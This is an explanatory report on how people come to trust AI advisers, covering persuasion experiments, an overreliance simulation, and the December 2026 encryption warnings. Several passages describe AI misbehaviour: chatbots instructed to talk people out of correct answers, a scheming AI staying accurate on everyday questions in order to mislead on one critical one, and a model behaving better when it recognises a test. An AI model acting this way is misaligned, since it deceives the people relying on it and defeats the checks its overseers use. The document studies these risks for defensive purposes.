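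Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred advice from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a 164-pound man from a photograph, received the figure 163 pounds as advice, and guessed again. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

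Logg and colleagues compared the weight that each group gave the advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted). People moved further when they thought the advice came from an algorithm, even on questions of taste and romance:

| What people estimated | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from "other people" |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| A song's place in next week's chart | 0.37 | 0.21 |
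| How attractive one person would find another | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result in the last row, and the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

The two sets of results fit together because participants in the 2019 experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also reused the airline task without showing anyone past results, and 88% of participants chose the model over another participant's prediction. Only 66% chose it over their own, so part of the apparent distrust of computers is confidence in oneself. In the 2015 studies, people who had seen no results also either preferred the model or were about evenly split. Later writers often cited the 2015 studies as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, but the studies did not show this.

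People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that an algorithm had combined the guesses of 314 people. Such an average is nearly always better than one person's guess, so participants should have moved their own estimates almost all the way to it, but they moved them only 34% of the way. Seventy American national-security professionals gave little weight to any advice, less than ordinary participants did. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were also less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

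A 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues found that people resist algorithms more on subjective tasks, according to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026). Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. In a 2025 study described in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), warnings helped people correct an AI's forecasts for unusual cases.

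A 2024 review cited in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) found that people working with AI did not, on average, outperform whichever of the two was better alone. To find out why, researchers have to count separately how often people accept correct AI advice and how often they accept incorrect advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for cases in which the person and the AI at first disagreed. It also recommends having the person and the AI judge independently instead, then combining their answers.

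### Chatbots that are always right or always wrong

Four experiments by Jones and colleagues tested whether people can learn how reliable an adviser is when, like a chatbot, it can argue for its answer instead of just giving a number, as a formula does. People discussed five of thirty reasoning questions with the adviser. Each question had two possible answers. For example, one question asked whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would have the smoother surface. Students got about half of the questions right.

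The researchers secretly told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In two of those four it agreed with the participant's answer, and in the other two it disagreed. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many people switched to the chatbot's answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and the rest received no feedback.

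| Experiment | People | Last question | Feedback | Switched after four right | Switched after two right, two wrong | Switched after four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | One they were unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | One they were unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | One they had right and were surest of | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
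| 3 | 97 students | One they had right and were surest of | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | 140 American adults | One they were confident about | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

When people got feedback, they followed a chatbot with a good record far more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no measurable difference. In the third experiment, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded 48% of people and the always-right one 38%, but a gap that size could easily be chance. The result shows only that people couldn't tell which kind of chatbot they had, not that they prefer bad advisers.

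The 67% in the third experiment was a bad outcome for the participants, because the chatbot argued for the wrong answer in all of those last conversations. Its perfect record helped it talk people out of correct answers that they were, on average, 95% sure of.

Yet following the chatbot was a sensible bet. The participants had just learned that two of their four earlier answers, which they had also been confident in, were wrong, while the chatbot had been right all four times. A standard rule for someone who starts with no idea of an adviser's reliability estimates the chance of another right answer as (hits + 1) ÷ (tries + 2), or 5/6 here. The participants couldn't know that the researchers had told the chatbot to argue for a wrong answer next. They were in the same position as the client in Sobel's example, whose adviser tells the truth until an important question comes up and then lies.

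### Reliance that starts high

Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the chatbot from the start, and that reliance fell only when feedback exposed errors. They had expected people to be wary until the chatbot proved itself. In the first experiment, when a chatbot that was right half the time disagreed with people, the share who sided with it fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth. For a chatbot that was always wrong, the share fell from 56% to 35%. When the chatbot was always right, reliance had little room to rise. In the fourth experiment it went from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, a change that could be due to chance.

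People who received no feedback noticed some errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, the chatbot persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. They could resist a false claim on a subject they felt sure about, but they did not become more sceptical of the chatbot on the next question. In the second experiment, people followed the always-wrong chatbot as often as the always-right one, although in a survey afterwards they rated the always-wrong one as wrong more often.

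The fourth experiment compared a chatbot with human advisers, who were other participants. Both had the same instructions to argue for a given answer, and the people they advised were not told which kind of adviser they had. People ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human 65%. These figures overstate how often either adviser changed someone's mind, because they cover all five conversations, including those in which the adviser supported the person's original answer. In the last conversation, the adviser always disagreed. There, a perfect record made the chatbot much more persuasive but made little difference for humans, who persuaded 51% of people after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one.

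The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and they sometimes supported a correct answer with invented facts. The chatbot's messages were about four times as long, and 94% of the people who received them correctly guessed that they came from an AI. So the experiment shows that a chatbot argues better than an untrained stranger, but not that people would follow a chatbot over their doctor. Unlike the photograph experiment, it can't isolate the effect of knowing that an adviser is a computer, because the two kinds of adviser gave different arguments.

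The chatbot's arguments mattered a lot. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message naming the chatbot's answer. With feedback, that message persuaded 25% of people when the chatbot had always been right and 6% when it had always been wrong, compared with 67% and 21% for a full conversation. Chatbots that flattered people were more likely to persuade them, but the researchers did not vary flattery deliberately, so something else may explain the link. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as experts in the subject were not.

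Participants were also poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, the researchers had told the always-wrong chatbot to mislead participants. Those who talked to it rated honest error and an instruction to mislead them as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). Someone who mistakes deception for error may keep using an adviser they should drop.

These experiments have several limits. Three of the four used students at one American university, and the fourth used American adults recruited online. Participants did not earn more for correct answers. All the conversations took place in one session, while many people use a chatbot for months. The questions were short puzzles, and the researchers excluded anyone who admitted looking up the answers. In ordinary life people can look things up, although many questions about health, careers or politics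 have no definitive answer to find. A chatbot designed to be wrong four times in a row is also unusual. The experiments used GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which are no longer the strongest models available.

### Judging the answer instead of the record

Other recent studies also suggest that people often judge advice one answer at a time, by whether each answer seems good enough. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies in which people received AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas. In the first, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI but changed their minds equally often for both. In the second, participants talked to a real chatbot, and neither its past performance nor how trustworthy they found it affected how much it persuaded them. In the third, good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons at all,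 though absurd reasons may have put them off.

This habit is understandable for moral questions, because nobody can reveal the correct answer afterwards and an adviser's record is hard to establish. It is riskier for factual questions. A wrong vaccination date looks as plausible as the right one, so a person who judges only the answer has no reason to doubt it.

The skin-cancer study by Ventura and colleagues tested whether practice helps. Participants judged fifteen AI predictions without learning which were right, and their trust did not move closer to the AI's accuracy over time. Telling people in advance about the AI's weaknesses improved their ratings of individual predictions. The researchers showed one group that slightly blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's verdict. General information about confident and unconfident predictions made no reliable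 difference. The fifteen cases a participant happened to see mattered much more than anything the researchers had said beforehand.

Computer advice often reaches people through an expert, so people may blame or credit either one. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students choosing courses with an academic adviser. In half of the versions, the adviser at first failed to notice that a course was not allowed. The adviser then found the problem in a rule book, learned of it by asking an AI tool, or was told about it by an AI that monitored the conversation. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable.

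People whose adviser had made the mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return. The AI that caught the mistake gained no trust. A corrected error is evidence that the adviser can be wrong and that the safety check works, but participants seem to have counted only the evidence against the adviser. Each person saw only one conversation, and the AI was always right, so the experiment can't show how trust would develop over many visits or after the AI made an error.

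### When people see others accept without checking

All these experiments study people one at a time, but many people first see AI when their colleagues use it. To explore what happens in a group, *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) uses a computer simulation of 400 people who face a series of tasks. Each simulated person can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer, or check the AI's answer, which takes effort.

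Each person keeps a running tally of how often the AI has been right, partly right or wrong, and trusts it accordingly. Someone who checks an answer adds its true result to the tally. Someone who accepts an answer without checking learns less, because the result counts for less and sometimes looks better than it was. This rule alone roughly reproduces the older findings. People who check a poor AI's answers end up trusting it a little less than people who don't, and a good AI gains trust.

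People then tend to choose the option that seems most valuable. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of 10 times its value, so small differences in value produce fairly large differences in behaviour. Biswas adds social proof, the tendency to feel that something is fine because others do it. The value of accepting an answer rises with the share of a person's contacts who accepted one unchecked in the previous round.

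Suppose someone values solving a task alone at 0.40, accepting the AI's answer at 0.50 and checking it at 0.55. If social proof has a strength of 0.3 and 80% of her contacts accept without checking, the value of accepting rises by 0.24, to 0.74.

| Option | Chance without social proof | Chance with social proof |
|---|---|---|
| Solve alone | 12% | 3% |
| Accept | 33% | 85% |
| Check | 55% | 13% |

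She has learned nothing new about the AI, but she has almost stopped checking its answers. In the next round, her contacts see one more person accepting the AI's answers, which pushes them to check less too. In a cascade, by contrast, people copy others because they take others' choices as evidence.

Biswas measures over-reliance by scoring each answer that someone accepts unchecked as 1 if it is wrong and ½ if it is partly right, then averaging over all decisions. When the AI was poor and the tasks were hard, social proof raised this score from about 0.30 to 0.51, and the share of decisions in which people checked the AI fell from 29% to less than 1%. When people shared their experiences of the AI without this social pressure, their trust became more alike, but average over-reliance stayed at about 0.30.

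In the full simulation, over-reliance rose smoothly with the strength of social proof, and groups that started out trusting ended in the same state as groups that started out suspicious. A simplified version of the equations allows a population to tip suddenly from one state to another when social proof is strong enough. If real workplaces behave like the full simulation, checking would fade gradually, and managers might not notice.

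Biswas tried three remedies in a population where people had almost stopped checking because of social proof. The last column of the table shows regret, the average value people lost by not making the best choice.

| Remedy | Over-reliance | Share who checked | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 4% | 0.22 |
| Let people see others checking | 0.00 | 100% | 0.07 |
| Weaken social proof by 40% | 0.39 | 17% | 0.20 |
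| Cut the cost of checking by three-quarters | not reported | 12% | 0.24 |

Making checking visible worked best because the same social pressure then encouraged people to check. Making checking easier worked worst because people still felt drawn to do what their contacts did. But the comparison favours visible checking, because Biswas set the influence of seeing others check at 1.0, more than three times the influence of seeing others accept. Lower settings produced only a partial recovery.

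The model is a simulation with no human participants. Biswas chose the strength of social proof instead of estimating it from behaviour, so the figures show only what could happen under the model's assumptions. The model also assumes that people can see whether others check AI answers. That is doubtful for chatbots, which most people consult in private, but more plausible in an office, where colleagues share documents and talk about how they wrote them. An employer could test the effect of social proof by telling one group of staff how often their colleagues check AI answers and another how often their colleagues accept them unchecked, then comparing how much each group checks over the following months.

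## Could a society misjudge its AI advisers when it matters most?

Most evidence about trust in AI comes from small decisions, such as answering a puzzle in a laboratory or looking up a voting deadline. A mistake matters far more when the decision is whether to evacuate a city or replace the encryption that protects banks. The argument that a society could misjudge its AI advisers at such a critical moment has four premises:

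1. AI advice will inform some decisions that are large and hard to undo.
2. People's trust in that advice will come mostly from everyday use, news stories and what other people do.
3. Everyday reliability says little about reliability on those decisions, especially if the adviser or its owner has an interest in the outcome.
4. People will correct misplaced trust too late, or all at once.

If all four premises are true, trust at a critical moment could be too high, too low or split between groups. It could also be about right by luck, so disaster is a risk but not a certainty. The size of the risk depends on how well each premise withstands the objections to it.

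### AI advice in large decisions

Some large decisions already depend partly on AI. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) cites systems that find cancers in scans and systems that trade shares. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to replace their encryption faster, because AI companies had reported weaknesses in it.

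Officials rarely depend on a single adviser, however. A minister deciding whether to evacuate a city would hear from forecasters, engineers and the police as well as an AI system. The other advisers protect the minister from the AI's mistakes only if they reached their views separately. If the forecaster and the engineer both asked the same AI model, the minister hears one opinion twice. In 1948, 50 political writers all expected Dewey to win, and their agreement may have falsely reassured readers in the same way.

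Many large outcomes also come from small decisions made outside government. On the night of a flood warning, thousands of households might each ask an AI on their phones whether to leave. The premise is more likely to hold for households, which have nobody to check the answer, than for governments, which have staff and usually some time to check it.

### Where trust will come from

Some decision-makers can rely on specialist tests of AI instead of everyday impressions, on the questions those tests cover. A hospital can run a trial before it uses a system to read scans, and a ministry can look up how AI models score on ForecastBench. Most other people hear about such tests through the news, if at all.

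The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier raises a broader objection in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are much less gullible than commentators suppose. He argued that they compare a claim with what they already believe, look for good arguments, and ask whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them. He pointed out that propaganda usually fails to change minds, and that people who repeat a wild rumour seldom act on it. In 2016 many Americans told pollsters they believed that powerful people were abusing children in a Washington pizzeria. One man went there with a gun, while other believers left bad reviews of the restaurant online.

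Mercier's account fits much of the historical record, including the many Londoners who opened their shops on Black Monday. It also fits experiments in which people usually move only about a third of the way towards advice. But people can check a claim only if they have something to compare it with. In L'Aquila, residents had reason to think the officials were competent and meant well, and few could have known that the claim about energy was wrong.

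The same checks can make people reject true claims because they sound implausible, and Mercier thinks people make this mistake more often than they accept false claims. If he is right, a society is more likely to ignore a good AI adviser that warns of something strange than to follow a bad one into disaster.

Polls seem to support him, since few adults trust AI a great deal, but people who say they have little trust in it can still rely on it heavily. Low trust would also be a problem if the AI were correct.

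### From everyday questions to rare ones

An AI model is a general reasoner, so good answers to ordinary questions are some evidence about how well it will answer unusual ones. It also gets far more feedback than any earlier predictor. FitzRoy sent about 140 storm warnings a year. A popular chatbot answers more questions than that every second, so users would have many chances to find any serious weakness.

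Most of this feedback concerns questions with quick answers. Lukas Finnveden explains how this would affect AI forecasting in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). ("Epistemics" means the ways people work out what is true.) Developers can train a model to predict the next day's news as often as they like, because they soon learn the answers. For events one to twelve months away, they will have enough results to learn which kinds of reasoning work. For events more than a year away, they will have almost none and will have to rely on people's opinions of whether a forecast seems sensible.

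The problem is worse if an AI's owner has an interest in deceiving people. Like Sobel's dishonest adviser, an owner who wanted to mislead people about one important question would keep the answers to all the others accurate. The same would apply to an AI system with goals of its own. Finnveden suggests measuring the danger by having one team try to make an AI's forecasts for the next few months subtly misleading, while people who take its advice try to notice. If those people failed to notice, he thinks we should assume that a scheming AI could also mislead us about the long term, and probably about the near future in recognisably rare, high-stakes situations.

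A society could misjudge an AI adviser that handles everyday questions well but fails on rare, important decisions, because its everyday record can't reveal the problem. That record can still show competence, so it would be too strong to say that everyday use teaches people nothing about rare decisions.

### How people would find out

People today can consult more rival advisers than any earlier public could. Someone who doubts one chatbot's answer can ask another within a minute, and journalists do this as part of their work. Mistakes should therefore come to light one by one, and so far they have. Developers have responded to years of reported errors with fixes, and use has not collapsed.

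Comparing rival models' answers is a weaker check if the models make the same mistakes, as they may if they were trained on the same websites. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right almost 99% of the time. If instead each model is wrong half the time when the other is wrong, they are both right 85% of the time and both wrong 5% of the time. An answer they agree on is then right about 94% of the time, compared with 90% for one model alone.

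A shared mistake would also surface everywhere at once. Whether the resulting loss of trust faded or spread might depend little on how much people had trusted AI beforehand. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models public trust in the AI that governments use, together with the intensity of controversy about it. In a simplified version of the paper's equations, next month's controversy is what people still remember of this month's, plus any new controversy it sets off. If 70% carries over and each unit sets off another 0.2 units, a scandal of size 10 shrinks to 9, then 8.1, and dies out. If each unit sets off 0.4, the scandal grows to 11, then 12.1.

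That calculation doesn't include the level of trust. In the full model, trust and controversy affect each other, but the strength of these links still determines whether a shock fades, so a system can be fragile even when people trust it highly, or stable when they distrust it. The model is a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured these links for a real controversy.

This is the least certain of the four premises. Chatbots' public errors so far have been mostly small and scattered, so they don't show how people would react to one large failure that affected everybody.

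### What is new about AI

Earlier predictors changed slowly. The Literary Digest used much the same method in 1936 as in 1932, so its track record came from much the same poll that people were reading. AI companies replace their models every few months, often under the same product name. A user's two years of experience may therefore cover several different advisers, and they may know the current one least.

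A bad record can also become outdated. Someone who gave up on chatbots after a foolish answer in 2024 hasn't seen the later models and will keep judging AI by the old one. Under-trust may therefore last longer than over-trust, because regular users correct their opinions as they go, while people who have stopped get no new evidence.

Millions of people who use the same AI model also share its errors. Suppose that during a flood 10,000 households each ask a different neighbour whether to leave, and each neighbour independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. About 1,000 households get bad advice in every flood. If they all ask one AI model that is wrong in 1% of floods, an average of 100 households per flood get bad advice, a tenth as many. But in one flood out of a hundred, all 10,000 households get bad advice, and the rescue boats have to reach everyone at once.

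Copies of one model also have an advantage, because developers can examine all of them by examining one. Finnveden notes that researchers can repeat an experiment on the same AI adviser with different information, because they control what it has seen. This kind of test was not possible with the priestess at Delphi.

### Three ways to go wrong

A false assurance of safety does the most damage when the adviser earned its reputation in ordinary conditions. Suppose an AI system has monitored a dam for ten years without a mistake, and during the heaviest rain on record it reports that the dam is safe. If the system is as reliable as usual, the chance of collapse after that report is 0.1%. But the operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the system's skill doesn't extend to such extreme rain. In that case the report gives no information, and the chance of collapse is the 3% that engineers would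 expect in such a storm. The overall chance of collapse is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 3%, or about 1%.

If a collapse would cost $1 billion and lowering the water beforehand costs $2 million, the operator should lower it whenever the chance of collapse is above 0.2%. An operator who relied on the AI's everyday record would do nothing. A modest doubt about whether the AI's skill carries over beyond everyday conditions is enough to change the decision, even if the operator thinks the AI is probably right.

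The opposite mistake is to ignore a sound warning after false alarms. A storm or tornado warning can be worth obeying even if such warnings are right only one time in twenty. An AI system's past record may also not apply to its new version. Suppose an AI system for detecting disease outbreaks was right about one alert in twenty, and its replacement may be right about half. An official who thinks the improvement is as likely as not should give the next alert a 27.5% chance of being right, while one who goes by the old record gives it 5%. If closing a market is worthwhile above 10%, only the first official closes it. But companies nearly always announce that a new version is better, so the official needs test results, not just the announcement.

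A public can also divide over which AI to believe, as Americans have divided by party over the CDC. The harm depends on whether people need to act together. In a flood, a household that leaves is safe whatever its neighbours do. But suppose an epidemic will stop only if 70% of people get vaccinated, and half the public follows an AI that recommends the vaccine while the other half follows one that does not recommend it. The epidemic will continue, and the vaccinated will suffer too. On the other hand, a mistake by either AI reaches only half the public, and when the two disagree, people can tell that at least one is wrong, which they could not learn from a single adviser.

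### Should an AI's answer replace a person's own reasons?

Some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, argue that when an authority reliably outperforms you, you should replace your own reasons with its verdict instead of weighing the two together. Suppose an AI's diagnoses are right 90% of the time and a doctor's 70%, with independent errors. If the doctor always follows the AI, she is right 90% of the time. If she sides with herself in half of their disagreements, she is right only 80% of the time, so using her own judgment lowers her accuracy even though that judgment is well above chance.

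Lange, a philosopher in Munich, accepts that some AI systems could qualify as authorities in this sense but denies that their verdicts should replace a person's own reasons. Many AI systems give a verdict without reasons, so a doctor who discards her own has none left to help her notice a mistake. Such systems also don't show the hesitation that would make a patient doubt a human specialist, and their success leads users to assume that the systems have already considered everything the users know. Experts who always defer may eventually lose the skill to check the systems' verdicts.

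Lange proposes that people treat an AI's output as one strong reason among others. They should defer by default to a system that has shown it is reliable, but withhold or reconsider deference in four cases:

- The question is outside the area in which someone has tested the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A human or AI adviser of similar reliability disagrees.
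- The person has a reason of their own that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last condition is consistent with the arithmetic if the doctor knows when to trust herself. Suppose that when she is very sure of her diagnosis, she is right 98% of the time and the AI is still right 90% of the time. When the two disagree in those cases, she is right about 84% of the time and should overrule it. But this works only if her confidence is a reliable guide to her accuracy, and the students whom Jones and colleagues tested had often been confident and wrong.

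Lange's rule is harder to apply at a critical moment. Almost by definition, nobody has tested the AI on an unprecedented event, so under the rule people should nearly always not defer to it. The rule doesn't specify what they should do instead, and their own judgment of an unprecedented flood may be worse than the AI's. The condition about disagreement can also be abused, because anyone who wants to block a decision can produce a rival AI that disagrees and looks equally reliable.

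Lange concedes that few current systems meet his standard for deference. He thinks some narrow medical-imaging systems come close, provided they have gone through clinical trials and doctors can question odd results. For other systems, his account supports taking a precaution that makes sense whoever is right, as sleeping in the car does during an earthquake swarm.

### A warning that outsiders could not check

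The encryption warnings of December 2026 put people in this position. Encryption scrambles messages, payments and passwords so that only the intended recipient can read them. It depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Governments were already planning to replace some of it with "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to resist future quantum computers.

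The news came out in pieces:

| Date | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| Late November | Rumours spread that AI was about to solve P versus NP, a 55-year-old mathematical problem with large implications for encryption |
| 30 November | Anthropic published a theoretical attack, found by unreleased AI models, on some of the new post-quantum standards |
| 2 December | The NSA urged a faster switch to those standards, because AI companies had reported weaknesses in systems now in use. The same day, it and two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" |
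| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery and said it was separate from the one Anthropic had published |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses separately, while testing unreleased models |

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026) named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that the new standards did not have them.

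The official messages were consistent but easy to misread. A weakness can be harmless today and still justify hurrying, because replacing encryption takes years. More confusingly, officials told everyone to move to the new standards in the same week that Anthropic published a weakness in them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), which takes its title from a US official's attempt to calm the public, reports that independent cryptographers judged the weakness impractical to exploit.

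People guessed at what AI companies' nonpublic cryptography research had found. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes claims that common encryption methods were completely broken and that banks were days or weeks from exposure. The headline of Tangermann's *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (2026) went further than the article, which noted that no company had publicly announced such a breakthrough. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, much of the early talk looks like a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson had written that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells" and had predicted that some new algorithms would break encryption now in use. Readers seem to have mistaken his prediction for a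 report that this had already happened.

Outsiders heard the same account from two companies and two governments, but these were not four separate pieces of evidence. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who called the discovery "new" and "valid". He said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about who had made it to the NSA. His use of "valid" suggests that British experts had checked the mathematics, but he did not describe any check.

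The strongest evidence was that the companies brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, an expensive step that would make little sense if the weaknesses were imaginary. They also had a record that others could check. In July Anthropic had published two attacks produced by an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, one on a digital-signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used encryption standard. *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discussed them in detail the next day. That record makes it more likely that the companies can recognise a real weakness, but it is weaker evidence of how openly they would describe one they had decided to keep secret.

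The companies and governments also had interests at stake. A dramatic discovery advertises a company's models, and the joint statement argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Everyone involved wanted to avoid a panic, as Bertolaso had in L'Aquila, so "no immediate threat" is weaker evidence than it would be from someone indifferent to the markets. But unlike the officials in L'Aquila, these agencies also gave an instruction to prepare.

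For most organisations, the right action didn't depend on the secret details. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. Suppose a hospital must keep each patient's record secret for ten years and needs three years to change its encryption. A record it sends just before the change must stay secret until thirteen years from now. The hospital should hurry if the old encryption has a serious chance of failing within that time. It doesn't need to know which algorithm is weak to see that the chance has risen. Governments had already recommended the change, so a false alarm would mostly mean paying earlier for something the hospital had to buy.

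Bitcoin owners had no such safe option. Bitcoin relies on a type of encryption that featured in the rumours, and an owner could not replace it alone. Owners could only sell or wait, without knowing whether the discovery affected them. The price fell sharply, and nobody outside the companies and agencies could tell owners whether they were too fearful or not fearful enough.

The NCSC responded most calmly, advising urgent action on its existing timetable, which gives British organisations until the end of 2030 to protect their most important systems. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already used post-quantum encryption. If the switch succeeds and nothing breaks, the public may remember the warning as a false alarm, as many people remember the Year 2000 problem.

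Keeping the method secret was reasonable, because publishing it would have helped attackers before defenders were ready. But the companies could have made the claim easier to check. They could have published a digital fingerprint of the full findings (a short code computed from the document) and promised to release the document once most systems had changed. Anyone could then have confirmed that the released findings matched the fingerprint. The companies could also have let independent cryptographers with security clearance read the findings and report whether the official description was fair.

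### AI that improves public reasoning

Finnveden thinks AI could make societies better at handling such moments. He argues that hardly anyone in power wants an AI takeover or human extinction, so most of the danger comes from mistakes that better-informed people would avoid. He would more than halve his estimate of the probability of an AI takeover if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about the risk.

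He also expects early choices to have lasting effects, because people who reason badly have trouble recognising better ways of reasoning. People may be more willing to support a truth-finding method before they know whether its answers will favour them. It would therefore be easier to agree now on how to test AI advice about epidemics than to do so during one.

A serious objection to making AI more useful in public debate is that a system that is good at explaining the truth may also be good at persuading people of falsehoods. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, chatbots talked many people out of correct answers. In response to this problem, Finnveden wants AI that is much better at persuading people of true claims than of false ones. He suggests measuring the difference and running experiments to find out which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth. It isn't yet clear that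 such arguments exist for disputed political questions, where people disagree about what would count as the right answer. Finnveden also admits that careful forecasting has not caught on among human professionals, though he expects AI forecasting to spread more easily because developers already score their models with numbers.

### Records, tests and inspectors

A public record of scored answers for each version would address stale reputations. An assessor could put the same large set of questions to every new model and publish the results before most people had used it. The record would have to include old versions and failures, because otherwise a company could keep rebuilding a lost reputation by showing only its latest successes. Chatbots would also have to show users which version had answered them.

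Finnveden suggests that independent evaluators not only count an AI's right and wrong answers but also check whether it contradicts itself when talking to different audiences, and whether it becomes evasive on topics where its developer has a commercial interest. Evaluators could also have people discuss related topics with the AI and then test them on a subject. If those people did worse than others, the AI might be misleading them even if each of its statements was true. He would also ban companies from paying to have another company's AI speak well of them.

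Records of ordinary questions leave out rare cases, so those need separate tests. If a model is right less than 95% of the time on some kind of emergency, its chance of passing 59 independent tests in a row is below 5%. So 59 passes in a row are good evidence that it is right at least 95% of the time, and about 300 would support 99%. An AI model can take 300 tests in an afternoon, while a human forecaster might not see that many emergencies in a career.

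Realistic tests are hard to write. Past disasters are poor material because the model's training data may include how they ended. Finnveden recommends training some models only on older data, so that researchers can ask them about later events. He reports, though, that working out when a web page was written is surprisingly hard. Researchers could instead invent disasters, but these may leave out whatever makes the next real one unusual. A model might also recognise a test and behave better than it would in a real emergency.

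Stated probabilities would help in all three situations above. The dam operator needs to know whether "safe" means a 0.1% or a 1% chance of collapse, and the official with the outbreak alert needs a number to compare with the cost of closing the market. Two AIs that give a vaccine a 60% and a 75% chance of working divide the public less than one that says yes and one that says no. But the AI should state its probability for the specific case, including the chance that its usual skill doesn't apply. Scoring can check such probabilities only where many outcomes are known, so confidence in a probability for a unique event will depend on how well the AI has done on the most similar testable questions.

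None of these methods would reveal what a company does in private, such as instructing its model to favour certain answers or keeping a stronger model for itself, but assessors who work inside the company might. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. It too can remove confidential information from the reports, and it can request delays.

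These arrangements depend on the companies' consent. The companies chose the assessors, so an assessor who wants to keep its access has a reason to be tactful. Rating agencies had a similar reason when banks could take their business elsewhere. The public also has to trust the assessors, because it can't check the private evidence behind their reports. This is less of a problem if several assessors with different sponsors see the same evidence. Finnveden would like the organisations that verify AI systems to have different political affiliations, so that as many people as possible have one they already trust. In December 2026, such a panel could have read the encryption findings and told the public how worried to be.
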